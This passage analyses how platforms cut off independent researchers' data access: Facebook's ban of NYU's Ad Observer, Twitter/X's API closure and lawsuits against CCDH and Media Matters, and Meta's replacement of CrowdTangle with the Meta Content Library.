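On the day of the ban, Mike Clark (2021), a product management director at Facebook, explained the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*. He wrote that the extension scraped data in breach of Facebook's terms and collected information about people who had not consented. He also said Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had strengthened that order after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

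There is little dispute that Ad Observer broke Facebook's terms, which banned automated collection without permission, though it collected only from pages its volunteers had opened. The FTC order was a much weaker justification for the ban. Facebook had been citing it since October 2020, when an executive wrote that the company reported such scraping to the agency as a privacy incident, according to Techdirt's *Facebook's Threat to NYU Researchers* (2020). Facebook retreated soon after the ban, telling *Wired* that the researchers had broken privacy rules it had written in response to the order, and not the order itself, according to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*.

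On 5 August Samuel Levine, acting director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. He called Facebook's suggestion that the order had required the ban "inaccurate", and explained that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook's general counsel had promised a week earlier to keep the agency informed, but the company then invoked the order in public without warning the agency. Levine wrote that he hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext.

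Levine's letter clarified the order but did little for the researchers. He wrote that the FTC does not resolve individual disputes between Facebook and third parties, and he did not tell Facebook to restore the accounts. The order allowed an exception but did not require one, so Facebook could still refuse.

Outside the company, Stratechery argued in October 2020 that the order was hard to read as anything but an instruction to stop the extension. But the passage it quotes from the 2019 order forbids Facebook to misrepresent how well it protects data, including what it lets third parties see. Jonathan Mayer, a computer scientist and lawyer at Princeton, pointed out that the order governs how Facebook shares information and leaves users free to volunteer theirs. Levine's reading supports Mayer's, and the FTC enforces the order.

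### The case for Facebook

Stratechery's argument about trust is stronger. Chrome warned anyone installing Ad Observer that the extension could "read and change" their data on all of facebook.com, which includes their friends' posts. The friends had not agreed to this, and only NYU's promise limited what the extension took. The app that supplied Cambridge Analytica had broken a similar promise, and critics blamed Facebook for failing to enforce its rules, so the company had good reason not to rely on a researcher's word.

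Facebook could check what the extension collected by reading its public code. That check is incomplete, because an update can change what an extension collects and most volunteers would never look. But many popular extensions, including password managers, need similar access to the pages a person visits, and Facebook did not ban their makers. Techdirt points out that Cambridge Analytica's data came through Facebook's own API, from a developer who had signed an agreement with Facebook, whereas NYU's came from users who had chosen to install a tool.

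Facebook also complained to the newsletter Platformer, for *Facebook scrapes some researchers*, that the extension could collect the name and photo of a private individual who paid to promote a post, such as a fundraiser, and that comments on adverts might also reach NYU. ITPro, however, reports that the extension collected data only from inside the advert and took no comments. Clark also said that the researchers had put the data in a public database, which was offline by then.

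Edelson replied that the "users" were advertisers, that all Facebook adverts are public, and that nobody can advertise without a public page. Alan Mislove, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, argued similarly at the same hearing, published as the House Science Committee's *The Disinformation Black Box* (2022), that when Facebook cites privacy to withhold advertising data, it is protecting advertisers. This is right about campaigns and companies, but less convincing about someone who paid a few dollars to promote a fundraiser and did not expect to appear in a research database. Platformer judged the harm extremely minor and suggested that Facebook might have accepted an extension that collected slightly fewer kinds of data. If so, the two sides were close to a compromise.

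Facebook had also offered the team an alternative in early 2021, when it invited researchers to use its own secure platform to study how election adverts were targeted. Clark called this dataset more comprehensive than NYU's, and for the period it covered he was probably right, because 16,000 volunteers can't see every advert. But it covered only the three months up to election day, and researchers complained that they had to work on a laptop supplied by Facebook, where they could not run their own software. It also wouldn't have been a good substitute for the audit, because finding political adverts that Facebook has failed to identify requires data that Facebook hasn't already sorted.

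Facebook's choice of what to disable is the hardest part of the ban to justify on privacy grounds. It closed the researchers' accounts, which gave them access to data Facebook had chosen to release, while the extension that supposedly endangered users went on collecting data. Edelson told The Markup that a company worried about the extension would have sued, blocked it technically or asked browser makers to remove it. Facebook had already used technical measures against ProPublica. In its defence, closing accounts is an ordinary penalty for breaking the terms, and suing academics would have been harsher. Still, the ban deprived the public of a research tool and gave users no extra privacy.

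Edelson suspected that Facebook had a commercial motive. Other monitoring projects, such as The Markup's Citizen Browser, had not been banned, and she thought the difference was that hers published how advertisers targeted their audiences, which is valuable information for Facebook's competitors. She conceded that the company had a rational interest in controlling that information. She has also credited Facebook with releasing more advertising data than YouTube or TikTok.

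### How the dispute ended

Facebook had not restored the accounts when Edelson testified on 28 September 2021. The team's work stopped for about nine months, and the public website reopened on 3 August 2022, a year after the ban, according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *New, enhanced AdObservatory.org provides transparency & insights on digital political spending* (2022). Edelson later moved to Northeastern. WHYY's *How external researchers struggle to understand the 'black box' of Facebook* reports that she and McCoy were still banned and depended on a research partner for data. A Meta spokesperson declined to discuss the details. The Ad Observatory later closed for lack of money, according to a project notice that a user quoted in April 2024 on Firefox Stats' *Ad Observer* page.

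### AlgorithmWatch's Instagram study

Ten days after the NYU ban, the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch (2021) revealed that it had already given up a similar project. From March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers had installed an add-on that copied their Instagram feeds so researchers could study which posts the algorithm favoured. AlgorithmWatch concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures showing their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians reached more people when their posts contained no text. Facebook denied both claims and called the research flawed without explaining why. The German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* used the same data to show that far-right posts appeared higher in users' feeds.

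In early May 2021 Facebook asked AlgorithmWatch for a meeting. By AlgorithmWatch's account, Facebook said the project broke its terms and that the company would have to move to "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the issue. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. It closed the project on 13 July and deleted its data because it could not risk going to court against a company worth a trillion dollars. Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had not threatened to sue and had been looking for a way to continue the study while protecting users' privacy.

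Facebook had better grounds for its privacy complaint against AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project than for the one against NYU. An Instagram feed consists largely of other people's pictures, and those people had not joined the study. AlgorithmWatch responded that its server deleted their data on arrival, but this means the data did reach the server. EU data protection law makes some allowance for scientific research, but AlgorithmWatch gave up the project before Facebook filed any lawsuit, so no court decided whether it qualified.

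### Legal risks in the United States

American researchers who collect platform data without permission face similar pressure, because the company can sue them for breach of contract if they break its terms of service. Facebook's terms forbid scraping, creating accounts for research, and helping anyone else do either. A volunteer who installs an extension could therefore also be in breach. The Knight Institute described these risks in a January 2022 white paper, *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*. The institute thinks that researchers would have good arguments against enforcing such terms where they conflict with the public interest, but that few could afford to test those arguments in court.

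The other risk comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which creates civil and criminal liability for anyone who obtains information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access they have. The Justice Department had sometimes read this to cover breaches of a website's terms. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the law by asking whether a person is allowed to access the information. Someone who is allowed to open a file doesn't break this law by opening it for a forbidden purpose.

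On a broad reading, the ruling protects a researcher who uses software to copy pages that her account can already open. But the Court declined to decide whether a contract can count as a gate or only a technical barrier can. A platform might therefore reword its ban on automated collection as a ban on entering the site to collect data automatically. The ruling also left unclear whether it protects a researcher who gets past a test designed to block software, or who continues after the company has expressly withdrawn her access.

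### The safe harbour proposal

The Knight Institute proposed a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith research from account bans and legal action, and researchers later adapted the idea for AI testing. In August 2018 the institute asked Facebook to add one to its terms, and more than 200 researchers backed the request the next year. Facebook considered the idea for months and then refused, claiming that it could not tell good-faith uses of research tools from bad ones. If Facebook had agreed, the NYU dispute would have been about whether Ad Observer met published conditions.

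The Institute then turned to legislation. Its draft bill would rule out civil claims and criminal liability for people who collect public information or advertising data by scraping, through data donation or with research accounts. In return, a project would have to:

- aim to inform the public about a matter of public concern, and use the data for nothing else;
- take reasonable measures to protect users' privacy, under rules written by the FTC;
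- keep the data away from government surveillance;
- avoid placing a material burden on the platform's operation.

The draft protects projects regardless of the researcher's credentials, so a freelancer could qualify as easily as a professor. However, if a platform sued, the researcher would still have to convince a court that her project met the conditions.

Ad Observer fits this draft closely because the text expressly covers browser extensions and advertisers' names. But the law would not have prevented the ban, because it blocks lawsuits and prosecutions and does not stop a company from closing a researcher's accounts or cutting off its own API. A law like this would have helped AlgorithmWatch much more, since it gave up because it feared going to court.

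U.S. senators included a safe harbour in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would also make platforms share data with approved researchers. At the 2021 hearing, Jay Obernolte, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether a safe harbour should also protect platforms, since handing over data could expose them to liability. Edelson said she would have to ask the lawyers. Rebekah Tromble, a George Washington University scholar who has worked with Facebook and Twitter, had blamed many of the limits on sharing on cautious company lawyers, arguing that they fear liability more than they fear the research. The 2022 version of the bill offered immunity to both platforms and researchers but did not become law. When Senators Coons and Cassidy introduced a later version, the Knight Institute welcomed it and warned that people who study the platforms still do so "under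 the threat of serious legal liability".

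## Twitter's closure of its research API

Facebook's ban in 2021 affected one team and the people who relied on its tools. Less than two years later, Twitter ended free data access for almost every academic who used it. Elon Musk had bought the company in October 2022, and he renamed it X in July 2023.

### What academics had before 2023

The allowance of 10 million tweets a month came with an API that Twitter opened specifically for academics in January 2021. Applicants described a research project, and those whom Twitter approved paid nothing and could search an archive that went back to 2006. (Nieman Lab put the cap at 100 million, but a Reuters report of November 2023, carried by the Deccan Herald, gives the same 10 million as Vogus's researchers.)

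Researchers had long worried that Twitter's older APIs returned a skewed sample of tweets. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) tested the newer research API on a wide variety of search terms and found that it returned almost complete results. This matters a lot for counting tweets, because if an API omits an unknown share of the tweets about a flood, a rise in the count may mean only that it omitted fewer that day.

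The same paper recommended collecting tweets afresh for each study instead of storing them. This was sensible at the time because Twitter required researchers to remove tweets that users had since deleted, and a fresh collection left those out automatically. But researchers who followed this advice had no archive of their own when the API closed. Twitter also generally let academics share large datasets only as lists of tweet ID numbers, which other researchers fed into the API to get the text back. Without affordable API access, those lists are close to useless for checking anyone's work.

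Much research came to depend on Twitter partly because politicians and journalists used it. Josephine Lukito of the University of Texas at Austin, who helped run a survey of affected researchers, told the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) that anyone who wanted to understand these groups had to study the platform where they talked. Tweets are also short texts, which software handles far more easily than video. Twitter also kept giving the data away. Bastos (2026), in *So Long Twitter, and Thanks for All the Tweets*, lists five kinds of API, plus databases of political communication that the company compiled for researchers, and recalls that people called the resulting scholarship "Twitter studies". After Facebook restricted access in 2018, academics had few other sources of data on this scale.

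Each researcher reasonably chose the best data available, and together these choices left the field dependent on a single supplier, Twitter, which had no obligation to keep providing data.

### The announcement and the new prices

Computer scientists at the University of Southern California already expected trouble in December 2022, according to *The Potentially Adverse Impact of Twitter 2.0 on Scientific and Research Communication* (Cohen, 2022). In early February 2023, Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API within a week. Research Live's *Calls for Twitter API to remain free for public-interest research* reported that developers would need a "paid basic tier" from 9 February. More than 83 organisations and 450 individuals signed a letter of protest, and the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that the change would disrupt thousands of projects. Tech Policy Press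 noted that some of these projects concerned emergency responses to wildfires and hurricanes.

Twitter then postponed the change several times and published its prices only at the end of March. In a letter in Common Dreams (2023), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of academics, journalists and civil society researchers, complained that the company had not consulted anyone. Twitter had its own academic advisory board and sat on working groups for an EU code on disinformation, but used neither. The Coalition meanwhile helped nearly 50 projects cope with the change, mostly those of junior researchers and people with little funding.

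These were the tiers in 2023. Twitter added the Pro tier in May, and *Wired* reported the enterprise quotas.

| Tier | Price per month | Tweets a program could read per month |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | almost none, though it could post |
| Basic | $100 | 10,000 |
| Pro | $5,000 | 1 million |
| Enterprise | $42,000 to $210,000 | 50 million to 200 million |

A hypothetical but fairly ordinary project might track false claims about voting by collecting 5 million tweets a month for the six months before an election, or 30 million in total. Under the old programme, the team would have used half its monthly allowance and paid nothing.

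On the Basic tier, collecting 30 million tweets would take 250 years and cost $300,000. On the Pro tier, it would take 30 months and cost $150,000, so the last of the data would arrive two years after the vote. To keep up with the election, the team would need the cheapest enterprise plan, at $42,000 a month, or $252,000 for six months. If Twitter were willing to sell a single month, the team could collect the tweets after the vote for $42,000. But by then some tweets would be gone, including those from accounts Twitter had removed for manipulation, which are the accounts this team most needs to see.

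The prices also favoured large buyers. A tweet cost one cent on the Basic tier and less than a tenth of a cent on the cheapest enterprise plan. Such pricing makes sense for selling data to businesses, but most academics need more than 10,000 tweets and cannot afford an enterprise plan.

### What the closure cost research

Reuters asked the Coalition to survey researchers in September 2023, and 167 academics and civil society researchers answered. They reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform. Another 47 were continuing, some with little prospect of new data. Most respondents said they cancelled or paused their work because of the API changes.

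The Coalition emailed the survey to its more than 300 members and to several academic mailing lists. People who had lost a project had more reason to reply than people who hadn't, and the Coalition had campaigned against the change. The results therefore don't show what share of Twitter research stopped. But if respondents answered honestly, the changes disrupted at least around 100 projects, and probably more, since the survey missed people who didn't reply and studies that were never started.

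Some individual losses are easier to judge than the total. Tim Weninger, an engineering professor at Notre Dame, told Reuters that his team was "flying blind" in its attempts to track information operations linked to China. One stalled project was about child safety on X. Indiana University's Botometer, which estimated whether an account was a bot, stopped working because it needed the API. Musk had cited Botometer when arguing about how many Twitter accounts were fake.

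The closure also made X's claims about itself harder to check. Lukito said that important research on the rise in hate speech had appeared between the takeover and the closure, and that much of this work had since suffered. In July 2023 X said that 99% of what users saw was "healthy", attributing the estimate to Sprinklr, a software company. Sprinklr would not confirm the figure to Reuters and said that X had prepared its recent reporting without Sprinklr's involvement. Under the old programme, a few academics could have tested at least part of the claim within weeks by measuring how much hateful content people posted, though they could not have measured everything users saw.

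Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024), in *RIP Twitter API*, used a broader measure, counting publications that used Twitter data. Their October 2025 revision, which dates and counts the decline differently from the first version, found 33,306 studies published between 2006 and 2024. The number of studies grew by a median of 25% a year until 2022, then by 0.6% in 2023, and fell by 13% in 2024.

The team searched eight databases for papers that mentioned Twitter near words such as "data" or "API". They read a sample of at least 50 papers from each database and found that 80% to 97% were relevant, depending on the database. The total therefore includes some irrelevant papers, but this matters less for the trend unless their proportion changed from year to year.

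The fall is harder to attribute to the API's closure. *RIP Twitter API* has no comparison group, such as studies of another platform over the same years. Many researchers had turned to Twitter during the pandemic, and that work was bound to decline. Others may have lost interest in X as its users changed, and databases sometimes add a year's papers late. The 2023 stall looks especially early to be mainly an effect of the closure, because most papers published that year would have used data collected before it. The 25% figure includes the years when the field was growing from almost nothing, so it isn't a forecast.

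However, the 13% could understate the damage because publishing is slow. Murtfeldt and colleagues expect further decline, since much of the 2024 research probably still used data collected before the closure. Publication data for 2025 and 2026 would be a much better test than data up to 2024. For now, the survey is stronger evidence that the closure stopped particular projects, and the publication count shows how much work had depended on a source that one company could close.

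A researcher quoted by Research Professional News called the changes awful but was glad that people were leaving Twitter, because it might push them to build tools for studying other platforms. His own lab was working on TikTok. But the alternatives are not safer. Most researchers who planned to switch chose Reddit, followed by TikTok and YouTube, and all three companies can change their terms too. Reddit began charging heavy commercial users of its API that same summer, and TikTok requires researchers to submit their projects for approval.

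### The company's reasons

Musk said in February 2023 that scammers and manipulators were abusing the free API to run bots, and that a fee of about $100 a month with an identity check would deter them. This doesn't explain the company's new free tier, which still let a program post up to 1,500 tweets a month but read almost nothing. The change was therefore harder on academics, who need to read tweets, than on bot operators, who need to post them.

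Musk also objected to other companies profiting from Twitter's data. In April 2023 he accused Microsoft of illegally training AI on it, and in July he blamed scraping by AI companies when the site temporarily limited how many posts people could read. This is a better argument, because tweets are valuable for training language models and a company has no duty to give a competitor something it could sell. But Twitter could have charged Microsoft and kept the academic programme. It already vetted academics and limited them to non-commercial work, and 10 million tweets a month is a tiny amount of text compared with what a large model is trained on.

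Money is the most convincing explanation for the closure. A former employee told Reuters that the decision came from an urgent need to raise revenue and cut costs, and X's US advertising revenue had fallen by at least 55% year on year in every month since the takeover. Charging academics could not have raised much, since nearly every researcher who spoke to Reuters said they couldn't afford it, so cutting costs is the better explanation. Musk had laid off thousands of people, including staff who worked on the research tools, and a programme that vets its users needs staff to read applications. X has not published what the programme cost, so outsiders can't tell how much closing it saved.

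There is little evidence that the company closed the API to silence critics. The new prices also affected app developers and hobbyists, and they ended harmless research as well as research that could embarrass the company. Lukito pointed out that people can no longer study expressions of joy on Twitter either. This conclusion about the company's motive does not extend to X's lawsuits.

### The ban on scraping

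A researcher who can't afford the API can still try scraping the website, but this breaches X's terms. Twitter banned scraping before Musk bought it, and in September 2023 X extended the ban to crawling, which it had previously allowed for programs that followed the site's published instructions. Since November 2024, the terms have also made anyone who views or collects more than a million posts in a day liable for $15,000 per million. The hypothetical election project would need about 165,000 posts a day, so it would stay below that threshold but still breach the terms. The European Commission fined X in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and X has since promised changes.

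It is unclear how far X can enforce such terms. In May 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed its complaint against Bright Data, a company that scrapes public websites and sells the results. Techdirt's *Musk's ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) explains that X lost partly on copyright grounds. Users own what they post, and the judge would not let X use a contract to claim control over copying that copyright law doesn't give it. That reasoning helps researchers who copy public posts, though it would help less if their scraping seriously strained X's servers.

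### The lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, published several reports after Musk's takeover arguing that Twitter failed to moderate hateful content and profited from it. On 20 July 2023 a lawyer for the company sent CCDH a letter threatening to sue and, according to Klepper (2023), accusing it of trying to harm Twitter's business. X sued within two weeks, alleging that CCDH had broken the terms of service by scraping tweets and had improperly obtained other data about the platform. It sought compensation for the advertisers who left.

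X sued CCDH over how it collected the data rather than for defamation, which would have required X to show that CCDH had published something false. But the advertisers had reacted to the reports, and copying some tweets had cost X very little. Kolodny's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* reports that Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". The Knight First Amendment Institute had argued in the case that companies should not be able to use contract claims to recover damages for harm to their reputation.

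X appealed. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Knight Institute again supported CCDH in a joint brief (EFF, *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, 2024). The appeal judges seemed sceptical of X's arguments at a hearing, apparently on 30 September 2026. One questioned the claim for contract damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. No ruling had emerged by early December. CCDH has won so far, but it has been defending the case for more than three years.

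### The lawsuit against Media Matters

Media Matters for America, a left-leaning watchdog, reported in November 2023 that X had shown adverts for major brands next to pro-Nazi posts. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued in Texas on 20 November, accusing Media Matters of having "knowingly and maliciously manufactured" the images in its report. X argued that the group had set up an account to follow extremists and big advertisers, then kept refreshing the feed until the two appeared together.

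X has a point that an account built to find bad pairings shows almost nothing about how often ordinary users see them. The fake accounts in the TikTok experiments had the same limitation. Researchers can deal with this by describing their method and not overclaiming. It is fair to dispute whether Media Matters did so, but doing it through a lawsuit is very expensive.

Media Matters has had much less success in court than CCDH. In August 2024, Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss X's lawsuit, accepting that a defendant who targets Texas companies can expect to be sued there (Fortune, 2024). An appeals court told him in July 2025 to reconsider whether the case belonged in California, but he kept it in Texas (Bloomberg Law, *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters' Texas to California Bid*, 2025). He relied partly on X's updated terms of service, which send certain disputes to that district,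 according to JD Journal. The same terms limit how researchers collect data.

X has also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. In December 2025 an appeals court overturned an order that had blocked those cases, ruling that Media Matters had waited too long to request it, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). Media Matters said it had already spent millions of dollars. In May 2025 the docket on PacerMonitor listed the Texas trial for 23 February 2026, but the two sides were still fighting over documents in April 2026. O'Connor then ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process, according to Brewer's *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* (2026).

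The Federal Trade Commission has also investigated Media Matters, which is challenging the agency in court. ACLU of DC's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) describes a brief supporting the group on free speech grounds. An official at the same agency defended good-faith research against Facebook in 2021, so researchers can't count on the agency's support from one administration to the next.

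### Whether the lawsuits deterred researchers

In the Coalition's survey, 104 of the 167 respondents said they worried about legal action over their findings or use of data. One, who had been studying how people discuss rape on X, moved the project to another platform, citing legal risk and doubts about the quality of data collected without the API. Several others would speak only anonymously. Lukito described a chilling effect on researchers who might otherwise scrape X or criticise it publicly.

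Travis Brown, a software developer in Berlin, sued X in November 2023 for closing his account after he published research that he said showed widespread far-right influence on the platform, according to Silicon UK's *Study*. As in Edelson's case, the platform could ban the account without a judge's approval.

Researchers who worried about being sued didn't necessarily give up their projects, and most people who cancelled or paused one blamed the API closure. The closure and the first lawsuit also came within six months of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. The threat of a lawsuit becomes pressing only once researchers have lost the API and have to consider scraping. The survey ran after X sued CCDH but before it sued Media Matters and before Judge Breyer dismissed the CCDH case, so it can't show whether researchers later became more or less afraid.

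## Meta's shutdown of CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Meta, lost its supply of tweets when Twitter ended free access to its API. Meta shut CrowdTangle down on 14 August 2024. Unlike Twitter, Meta offered researchers a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which covers more accounts and shows how many views a post received. But far fewer people can use the library, and they can export much less of its data.

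### What CrowdTangle showed

Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur founded CrowdTangle in 2011, at first to help community organisers. Newsrooms adopted it because it showed which Facebook posts were doing unusually well. Facebook bought the company in November 2016 and made the tool free. According to CrowdTangle's help pages, its media partners then grew from 300 to more than 10,000, and from 2019 Facebook added academics and fact-checkers and built tools for them.

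CrowdTangle users could search for a phrase and see which public pages, groups and accounts had posted it, when, and how many likes, comments and shares each post had received. They could build a list of accounts, compare how the accounts did over time, and get an email when a post from one of them was going viral. In 2021 the tool automatically tracked every public Facebook page with more than 25,000 likes or followers, and users could add smaller ones. It showed view counts only for videos.

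In 2020 Facebook gave election boards in every US state access to CrowdTangle so they could spot false claims about voting. Alba's *Meta pulls support for tool used to keep misinformation in check* describes how the voter advocacy group Common Cause used it during the 2022 primaries to find false stories about "ballot mules", people who supposedly dropped off ballots in bulk. Fabio Giglietto, who had caught the error in Facebook's links dataset, used CrowdTangle to detect accounts that shared the same links in a coordinated way. His software sent the results to fact-checkers three times a day.

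### The Top 10 lists

In 2020 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, set up an automated Twitter account with Giglietto's help. Every day it used CrowdTangle data to list the ten link posts by US Facebook pages that had drawn the most engagement. Right-wing commentators dominated the lists, and on 13 July 2021 Ben Shapiro held four of the ten places. Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* (2024) calls the lists an embarrassment for Facebook's executives.

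Facebook objected that reach, the number of people who see a post, would give a more accurate list than engagement. The objection was fair, since a post can draw thousands of comments from a small, devoted audience while millions see a duller one. A Nieman Lab writer (2021) examined the feeds of 173 people, too few to settle the matter, and found that the publishers they saw most fell somewhere between Roose's lists and the one reach list Facebook had released. Nobody outside Facebook could check properly because the company kept its reach data private.

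Facebook executives investigated whether Roose's lists were accurate, found that they were, and discussed starting a rival account. Gizmodo quotes an email in which Nick Clegg complained that "our own tools are helping journos to consolidate the wrong narrative". Some executives wanted to add reach data to CrowdTangle. Silverman replied that his team had tested this, and that false and misleading stories also rose to the top of lists ranked by reach. Others wanted Facebook to publish its own selected reports instead of giving outsiders a search tool.

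The second group won. *Inside Facebook's Data Wars* (Roose, 2021) reports that in April 2021 Silverman told dozens of employees on a video call that the company was breaking up their team and that he would no longer manage it day to day. Brian Boland, a vice president who had overseen CrowdTangle and argued for openness, had already left. He told Roose that executives liked the tool until it "became a problem and created press cycles Facebook didn't like". According to Axios' *Facebook's "see no evil" strategy*, Facebook said it wanted to integrate CrowdTangle into the team working on transparency. The article also notes that Facebook still shared more engagement data than YouTube or TikTok.

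That year Facebook began publishing reports on its most widely viewed content. One of them exposed the error in the links dataset, so the selected reports had some value as a check.

### From neglect to closure

Meta also stopped accepting new users in January 2022, according to Wikipedia, though some sources say 2021. ETCentric's *Concern Expressed Over Meta Scrapping CrowdTangle Filter* (2022) reports that Meta began an internal shutdown process in February 2022, then paused it. By that August Meta had stopped improving the tool, and Silverman, who had left, told the Senate that CrowdTangle was "dying", according to WHYY's *Meta mum on election misinformation efforts as midterms loom*. Clegg defended the closure in 2024 by calling CrowdTangle a "degrading tool", but Meta had by then neglected it for at least two years.

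Meta launched the Content Library more widely in November 2023, after a trial with selected researchers. On 14 March 2024 it told CrowdTangle's users that the tool would close in five months. More than sixty countries were due to hold elections that year. Fortune (2024) reports that in May dozens of organisations asked Meta to keep the tool running until at least January 2025. Members of Congress from both parties also wrote to the company. The European Commission opened proceedings, partly over the planned closure, and Meta responded by adding live election dashboards for EU countries. It still closed CrowdTangle on the planned date.

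CrowdTangle closed less than three months before the US presidential election. Bruns and Vodden, who study social media at Queensland University of Technology, write that approved applicants got full access to the Meta Content Library only in November 2024, so researchers had restricted access in the final weeks of the campaign.

### The two tools compared

The table compares CrowdTangle before its decline with the library as Meta and its documentation described it in 2026.

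| | CrowdTangle | Meta Content Library |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible users | Newsrooms, researchers, fact-checkers, businesses, public bodies | Researchers at universities and nonprofits that do research |
| Who vets them | Facebook | CASD, a French data centre |
| Facebook posts | Large pages and groups, verified profiles, pages that users added | Public pages, groups and events; profiles with 100 or more followers |
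| View counts | Videos only | Most posts with more than 100 views |
| Comments | Number only | Number and text |
| Search on the website | Facebook, Instagram and Reddit | Facebook, Instagram and Threads; top 1,000 results |
| Taking data out | Downloads and an API | Downloads for large or verified accounts; no post data from the API |
| Price | Free | Free, or $371 a month in one of the two clean rooms |

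The library's vetting is arguably better designed than CrowdTangle's because outsiders review the applications, whereas Facebook could turn down CrowdTangle applicants itself. The University of Michigan's data archive reviewed applications until December 2025, when Meta gave that role to CASD and moved applications to its own website (Meta, 2025). But the reviewers apply criteria that Meta wrote, which exclude commercial news organisations. Meta referred those organisations to its business tools, which it designed mainly for advertisers and page owners. As of July 2025, a review usually took two to four weeks and sometimes three to six months, according to Bellingcat's *Meta Content Library*.

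Nonprofit journalists who gain access to the Meta Content Library are also restricted in what they can publish. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle*, they may publish "research outputs" such as graphs and tables but no personal data. A reporter who used the library to find someone inciting violence could not name that person.

The library covers much more than CrowdTangle did, but the expansion took two years. In early 2024 it included personal Instagram accounts only if they were verified or had at least 50,000 followers. Meta lowered the follower threshold to 25,000 in April 2024, to 1,000 in November 2024, and to 100 a year later. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, estimated how much these cutoffs matter. From July to November 2024 they ran a fake Instagram account that simulated a user interested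 in the US election, and recorded every post that Instagram's Explore feed recommended. Accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers had produced 49% of those posts, accounts with fewer than 1,000 had produced 11%, and accounts with fewer than 100 had produced only 2.5%.

The first figure may overestimate what researchers missed, because the calculation appears to apply the cutoff to every account, while Meta's documentation exempts business and creator accounts. The calculation is also based on one account's feed. Still, it shows how often Instagram recommends people with small followings and suggests that the latest cutoff has largely solved this part of the problem for the Explore feed.

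Bekavac and Mayer counted 236 pieces of data that Instagram sent to the user's browser for one post, but the library's API offered only 100 of them. Judging by their names, some of the missing pieces record content warnings, fact-checks and limits on sharing, which a researcher studying Meta's moderation would most want. Both tools also leave out posts that Meta has removed, though a CrowdTangle user could at least have downloaded such a post beforehand.

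The library is most restrictive about downloads. Its website lets approved researchers download posts from Facebook pages with at least 15,000 followers and, according to Meta's April 2026 page, from Facebook profiles and Instagram accounts with at least 25,000 followers or a verified badge. Meta's *Data dictionary* already lists a minimum of 100 followers for Facebook profiles. So researchers can still export posts by politicians and large news organisations, which were CrowdTangle's main subject. They may download ten files a day, each with up to 100,000 posts, but only 500,000 records a week, or five full files.

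Most of the rest stays in a clean room, where researchers write code to search the library and can take out only results such as charts and tables. According to Meta's *Frequently asked questions*, they can't upload their own data to the version Meta runs. They therefore can't match Facebook posts there with survey answers or TikTok videos.

### The Tow Center comparison

The most widely quoted comparison of CrowdTangle and the Meta Content Library appeared a month before CrowdTangle closed, while both tools were running. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, the newsroom Proof News and the Algorithmic Transparency Institute compared the tools' features on eleven topics and interviewed researchers, some of whom had tested the library early. The library had fewer features on every topic. Its users could not follow how a post's popularity changed over time, track a list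 of accounts as a group, or open a direct link to a public post. The library did add comments and view counts.

This method shows what users can no longer do, but not how much each loss matters or whether the same search returns the same posts. Cameron Hickey, one of the people behind the method, told TechCrunch that the library had "1% of the features" and 10% of the usability, but these figures are impressions, not measurements. In Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*, Brandi Geurkink, who leads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, raised the more serious possibility that the library returns fewer posts. Researchers had told her that searches that used to return hundreds of results on CrowdTangle returned fewer than 50 on the library. These reports are anecdotal. Running identical searches on both tools before August would have tested them.

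Some of the comparison is also out of date. Within three months of its publication, Meta announced shared account lists and live dashboards in *New Tools to Support Independent Research*, a post it kept updating (Clegg, 2023). In July 2025, however, Bellingcat found that the library did not track a post's performance over time.

### Working in the clean room

Mimizuka and colleagues interviewed 19 researchers between October 2024 and February 2025. One European called the library's API "barely usable" because logging in took so many steps. An American information scientist said the limits on data made it "virtually useless" for his work. Another waited several weeks or perhaps months while his university's lawyers and Meta negotiated an agreement. Because the interviewees volunteered, researchers with complaints may be overrepresented, but Bruns and Vodden used the clean rooms themselves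 and described many of the same difficulties in 2026.

Researchers choose between two clean rooms. To use the one in Michigan, they connect to a virtual Windows computer, then from there to a virtual Linux computer, and then open a program to write code. According to SOMAR, the archive that runs it, new users since March 2026 have paid $1,000 for setup and $371 a month after that, or $5,452 for the first year. Meta's own clean room is free and opens in a browser, and Bruns and Vodden call it a vast improvement. But on the first of every month Meta deletes the data users collected there, leaving only their code and charts.

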